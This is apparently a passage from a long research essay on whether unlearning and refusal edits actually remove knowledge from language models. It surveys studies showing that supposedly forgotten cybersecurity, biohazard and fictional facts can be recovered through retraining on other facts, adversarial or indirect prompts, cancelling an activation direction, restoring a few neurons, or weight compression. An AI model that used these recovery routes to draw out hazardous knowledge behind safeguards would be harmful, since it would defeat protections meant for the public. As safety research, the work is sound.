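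One reason is that the measurement was taken at the last token before the reply, where activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Two random directions in 15 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.26, so a value near 0.1 is unremarkable. A small cosine at that point also doesn't show whether the two abilities depend on the same information in earlier layers, as they may. Directions also describe activations rather than weights. The toy neuron wrote "Sorry" and "Paris" along perfectly separate directions, but switching it off affected both.

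A direction can also remain readable after the model has stopped acting on it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful requests, and the harmfulness signal hardly changed. More surprisingly, they report a similar result for the refusal signal. Someone who looked only at the activations might have concluded that the models would still refuse. Similarly, a probe that finds a fact after an edit may not show that the model still uses it.

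These experiments also do not cover the detailed knowledge needed to carry out a harmful request. None of the studies compared a model's factual answers on refused topics before and after its refusals changed. Researchers could make that comparison with a ranking test such as K. Running the test on harmless questions that the model declines because it doesn't know the answer would also show whether the edit had changed what the model knows or only how readily it guesses.

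## Edits meant to delete knowledge that leave it in place

Edits that reduce refusal are meant to preserve a model's knowledge, while unlearning is meant to remove some of it, but both are usually judged by the model's answers. If an unlearning edit stops a model from stating a fact but leaves the fact in the weights, it has produced something close to a refusal. This is harder to notice than an ordinary refusal because the model answers wrongly or incoherently instead of apologizing, so its test results look like those of a model that was never trained on the subject.

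Researchers took up unlearning partly because refusal is weak protection. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that clever prompts can get past refusal training, and that nobody could extract dangerous knowledge that the weights don't contain. If an unlearning method only blocks access to the knowledge, the knowledge stays in the weights and someone could still extract it.

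### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would be different if the fact were different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second training run in which every document gave the year as 1949. If unlearning really removes the founding year, the weights that come out of the two runs should not differ in any way that depends on the year. In symbols,

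I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning process, Y for the true answer, and I for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If both years were equally likely at the start, the answer is worth one bit. Someone who could work out the right year from the edited weights 75% of the time would prove that at least

1 − H(0.75) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

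had survived, where H(0.75) is the uncertainty left in a guess that is right three times out of four. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning doesn't have to change that.

An edit that trains the model to avoid the true year does not meet the definition. If the true year is 1948, the edited model might give 1948 a probability of 1% and 1949 a probability of 99%. It would then get the question wrong every time, but anyone who knew about the edit could find the answer by picking the year the model avoids. For the same reason, a multiple-choice score far below the guessing rate is evidence that the knowledge is still there. One of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested could teach this kind of avoidance, because it trains the model on every option except the right one.

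### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Nobody can compute that mutual information for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They start with independent facts, meaning knowing some of them doesn't help anyone work out the rest. They apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on the correct answers to four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth.

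The retraining data contains neither the test answers nor anything that implies them, so retraining can't teach the model those answers. It can only undo a general tendency to get such questions wrong. If accuracy on the test facts recovers, the knowledge must have remained in the weights after the edit.

Ordinary relearning tests do not easily distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. If a model regains lost knowledge after 100 training steps, it is hard to say whether 100 is few enough to show that the knowledge was still in the weights. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow down fine-tuning, which could make hidden knowledge look removed. If researchers retrain the model on some facts and test it on others that are independent of them, they can train for much longer without giving the answers away.

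Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions: the years of 20th-century events, exam subjects from MMLU, hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, and invented birthdays for invented people. For each test, they retrained the model on 628 questions and then tested it on 157 others. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts and lowers it on other text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the activations in some layers when the prompt is hazardous and preserves them otherwise. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, Deeb and Roger considered only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep by at most 5%.

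Their measure of success is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the retraining too, so practice with the question format can't explain a high rate. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods.

That figure slightly overstates the recovery. If an original model scores 75% and the unlearned one returns to 66%, the rate is 88%. But a model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would score 25%, for a rate of 33%. Measured from the guessing level, the unlearned model recovers (66 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25), or 82%, of the original's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still hidden rather than removed.

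Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because they had to preserve the model's other knowledge. They applied RMU with increasing strength to the set of historical years. Even when the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, retraining brought back much of what it was supposed to forget, so the edit had damaged the model's answers without removing the facts.

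Results differed for the invented birthdays, which were random, so no model could have known them before the researchers added them by fine-tuning. A model without this fine-tuning reached at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after retraining on the others, which confirms that learning some birthdays barely helps a model predict the rest. For models that had learned and then unlearned the birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods.

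A recovery rate below 35% is close to that of a model that had never seen the birthdays. Such a model's rate would be 31.2 ÷ 98, or about 32%, if the original model learned the birthdays about as well here as in a related experiment, where it reached 98% accuracy. Gradient difference and wrong-answer training may therefore have removed most of these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on freshly taught facts can overstate how well unlearning works.

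The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model with facts in a known place. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and trained the second half to suppress some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the others, although the first half of the network hadn't changed. Retraining raised it back to 83%. The test therefore detected knowledge hidden in one quite selective, though artificial, way.

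One way to check whether an edit deleted knowledge is to retrain the model on some of the targeted facts and see whether it recovers the others. This test can't be used for skills, because nobody knows how to divide a skill such as writing software into pieces so independent that practising some would not help with the rest.

### Models trained to forget cybersecurity

Deeb and Roger did most of the unlearning themselves, but in the Anthropic Fellows study of November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had already released. These models had been trained to forget a body of text about cybersecurity, and were tested on WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on the same subject. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the figures, which cover 23 models and 1,987 questions, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

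The researchers scored each model in two ways. The usual method checks which letter the model chooses, A, B, C or D. The other leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer.

After unlearning, a model can score at the guessing level when graded on answer letters and still score perfectly when graded on answer text. This would happen if, on every cybersecurity question, it gave each of the four letters a probability of 25% but gave the text of the right answer three times the probability of the text of any wrong one.

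Some of the 23 models scored close to 25% when graded by answer letter. When the researchers compared full answers instead, 14 of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Random ranking would put the right answer first on about a quarter of them.

Some of that may not be knowledge of cybersecurity. The right answer to an exam question is sometimes the most natural-sounding one, and the original model presumably got some questions right that way. An unlearned model could rank the answers to those questions correctly without retaining any knowledge of the subject. Testing a model that was never trained on cybersecurity would show how many questions can be answered from such clues alone.

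新智元 describes two ways in which knowledge stayed hidden in the unlearned models. In some models, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input sets it off. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

In others, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and is then suppressed shortly before the output. Four methods worked like this: gradient ascent; NPO, which treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid; its variant SimNPO; and TAR, which is designed to resist tampering. They amplified a group of neurons that were already active on all text, making them 3 to 50 times as active, and up to hundreds of times as active in TAR's case.

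Both patterns resemble refusal. A topic trigger works much like a safety refusal, except that it garbles the model's computation instead of producing an apology. Blocking near the output is closer to the toy example, in which a neuron's weight for "Sorry" increased while the score for "Paris" stayed the same.

The most convincing evidence comes from models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted these models' internal activity in one common direction whenever they read a cybersecurity question. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must have had most of them before the shift was cancelled. This also means that a model can fail the ranking test and still have the knowledge.

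In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Alone, this would be weaker evidence, because the restored values come from the original model and might have carried some knowledge. But a few dozen neurons are very few, given that deleting a single fact in the companion study took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

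Those deletions also suggest what a model does when it loses access to a fact. After the researchers disrupted the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered from the remaining clues and named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. By contrast, in most of the models trained to forget cybersecurity, the top-ranked answer usually stayed the same.

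### Asking in other ways

Researchers can test for hidden knowledge by changing the questions, without examining the model's internals. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft Research study that did this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. The researchers compared four methods that fine-tune the model with two that work through the prompt, according to *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026).

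Adversarial prompts retrieved the supposedly forgotten information from the fine-tuned models in 72.8–84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. Unlearning had therefore lowered the success rate by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. The most effective type of prompt succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, and multiple-choice questions were the least effective, at 45–70%.

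These results are worse than one might expect, because the models had learned about the authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that kind of knowledge easiest to remove. However, RMU, the only method both studies tested, also did badly on the invented birthdays.

In seven languages other than English, the models produced the information in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, or about 3%. Unlearning may not be the reason, because TOFU is in English and the models may never have been able to answer questions about these authors in other languages. Crediting unlearning would require asking the original model the same questions. If it also succeeds about 3% of the time, unlearning made no difference in these languages.

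Questions that use a fact without asking for it are another way round a block. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark from such questions. A model that has unlearned Louis Joseph's French citizenship might fail when someone asks for his country, for example, but still give the right continent. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

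forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before

If a model answers 80% of the questions before unlearning and 20% after, its forget quality is 75%. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The task vector method subtracts the weight change that comes from training on the unwanted facts, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to the important words in those facts.

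| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Reasoning back from a false consequence | Eliminating alternatives | Same subject under another name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 83% | 89% | 33% | 69% |
| NPO | 72% | 61% | 27% | 31% | 60% |
| Task vector | 59% | 64% | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| RMU | 22% | 33% | 11% | 81% | 82% |
| Attention shifting | 6% | −16% | −44% | 71% | 62% |

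With NPO, the model lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that required it to reason backwards. Testing only direct questions would have greatly overestimated how much it had forgotten.

A negative number in the table means that the model did better on those questions after unlearning, so something besides knowledge affects the scores. After RMU, the model had lost 22% of its accuracy on direct questions and 82% on questions that used another name for the subject. The edit probably made the model worse at connecting the two names, or at producing usable answers to longer questions, since a model can't lose a fact under only one name. A low score on a multi-step question is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was removed.

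A high score isn't always evidence of knowledge either. If a question lists the candidates and rules out all but one, a model could find the answer by logic. Even in the chain about Louis Joseph, a model that no longer stored his citizenship might guess Europe from his name. These questions are good at exposing a model that fails a direct question about a fact but still uses that fact elsewhere.

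Qian and colleagues also measured how well the forgetting survives attempts to reverse it, and found all six methods vulnerable. Knowledge was often easier to recover through multi-step questions than through direct ones. Some of the risk comes from ordinary compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, an original weight of 0.49 and an edited one of 0.52 both become 0.5, which erases the edit. Methods that make small changes are the most vulnerable to this. A company that compresses an unlearned model to run it more cheaply could accidentally reverse the unlearning.

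### Reading internal activity

Internal measurements use a model's activations rather than its answers. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) run a question about a subject through the model, along with a version that removes the subject's identity. They subtract the second set of activations from the first, which leaves roughly what the subject contributes. They hypothesize that these differences point in similar directions across questions about a subject the model knows, and scatter when the subject is unknown.

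One of their scores averages the differences over small batches of questions and then compares the batches:

scatter = 1 − average squared cosine between batch directions

Scatter is one minus the square of the cosine between the directions, so a cosine of 0.9 gives a scatter of 0.19 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.91. In all ten chat models, which had 7 to 14 billion weights, scatter was lower for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's fictional authors, by 0.69 on average.

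This very clean separation may reflect how the questions were chosen rather than what the model knows. The Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, while the TOFU questions are about different invented people. Questions about a single subject would probably produce similar differences whether or not the model knew the answers. Peleg and colleagues got similar results with *Star Wars*, but that is also a single world, and they compared it with the same invented authors. Comparing questions about one famous author with questions about one invented author would be a fairer test.

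They also applied five unlearning methods to three models and tested whether scatter was related to how easily the knowledge could be recovered. Prompts containing examples recovered less knowledge when the scatter was greater, with a rank correlation of −0.50, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. For other kinds of attack, different internal measures were useful, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. Developers can't yet use these results to certify that a model has forgotten something.

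Internal measurements can miss stored knowledge when an edit is triggered by a topic. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, even though prompts can still draw the knowledge out. This is probably because RMU scrambles the activations whenever the topic comes up, so a probe reads only the scrambled version. The facts can still be intact in weights that the model no longer uses properly.

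### When suppression is enough

Suppression can still be useful. Deeb and Roger say that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, and that making it hard to access may be enough. If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, users can prompt the model but can't retrain it or change its neurons. A block that withstood every prompt would then keep the knowledge from them as well as deletion would.

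Researchers can't easily tell whether a block withstands every prompt, because they can try only some of them. Deeb and Roger describe how RMU withstood many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten ones. The Microsoft figures suggest that several current methods aren't close to withstanding every prompt. When weights are public, suppression still stops people who just download a model and ask it questions, which has some value if the developer claims no more than that.

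Deeb and Roger distinguish between whether information is still in the weights and how easily someone could make the model useful for the task again. Someone with bad intentions cares only about the second, so there is a case for caring less about where recovered knowledge comes from. Removing a subject from the weights offers little protection if brief fine-tuning on public documents can teach it again, while a method that made fine-tuning much slower would help even if it removed nothing.

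So far, edits meant to delete knowledge have not reliably prevented its recovery. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

Some recovery results overstate what a model has kept. Retraining on the forgotten material itself may measure how quickly the model learns, and a prompt with a strong hint may supply part of the answer. This objection is weak against Deeb and Roger's main result, because their retraining left out the facts they tested, and against the cancelled direction in the Fellows study, because that involved no training. It is stronger against the partial recovery of Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, which came from fine-tuning on harmful answers.

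### Models that never learned the facts

The natural baseline for unlearning is a model that was never trained on the facts. Peleg and colleagues call a model trained from scratch without the subject the ideal reference, but they consider it too expensive, so they used invented authors instead. Deeb and Roger's control with the birthdays is a small-scale version of this reference. So is the distilled network in Kodama and colleagues' experiments, which never regained its missing clause when trained on the other clauses.

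For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. Deeb and Roger's unlearned models, by comparison, recovered the knowledge after retraining on 628 questions that didn't include the answers.

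Filtered models had no stored knowledge of the hazardous subject, but they could still use information about it when it was in the prompt. Similarly, Merullo and colleagues' edited model lost some of its recall but could still use information in the prompt.

Developers have to decide on filtering before pretraining. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining for a model that already exists. Filters also miss some documents, and a few may be enough to teach a large model what they contain.

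Shilov and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), describe an alternative called selective gradient masking. While the model trains, documents about the unwanted subject can change only a small set of weights reserved for that subject. Deleting those weights after training removes the knowledge stored in them. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. The method was also more robust to mislabelled documents than filtering was.

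This last step is ordinary pruning. Orgad and colleagues tried to prune trivia without damaging other abilities and failed, but they were working on finished models that had stored their facts wherever ordinary training put them. Shilov and colleagues decided in advance where the model would store the knowledge.

Removable weights would also suit a developer who wants to limit some knowledge to trusted users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes work by AE Studio, gives the example of virology, which can help one person make a vaccine and another design a pathogen. Filtering the training data keeps such knowledge from trusted users too, because no version of the model ever has it. Suppression lets them keep it, but leaves the knowledge in every copy of the model. With removable weights, a developer could keep a complete model for trusted users and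 publish one without those weights. This would work only to the extent that training had confined the knowledge to the removable weights, and the evidence for this so far comes from small models.
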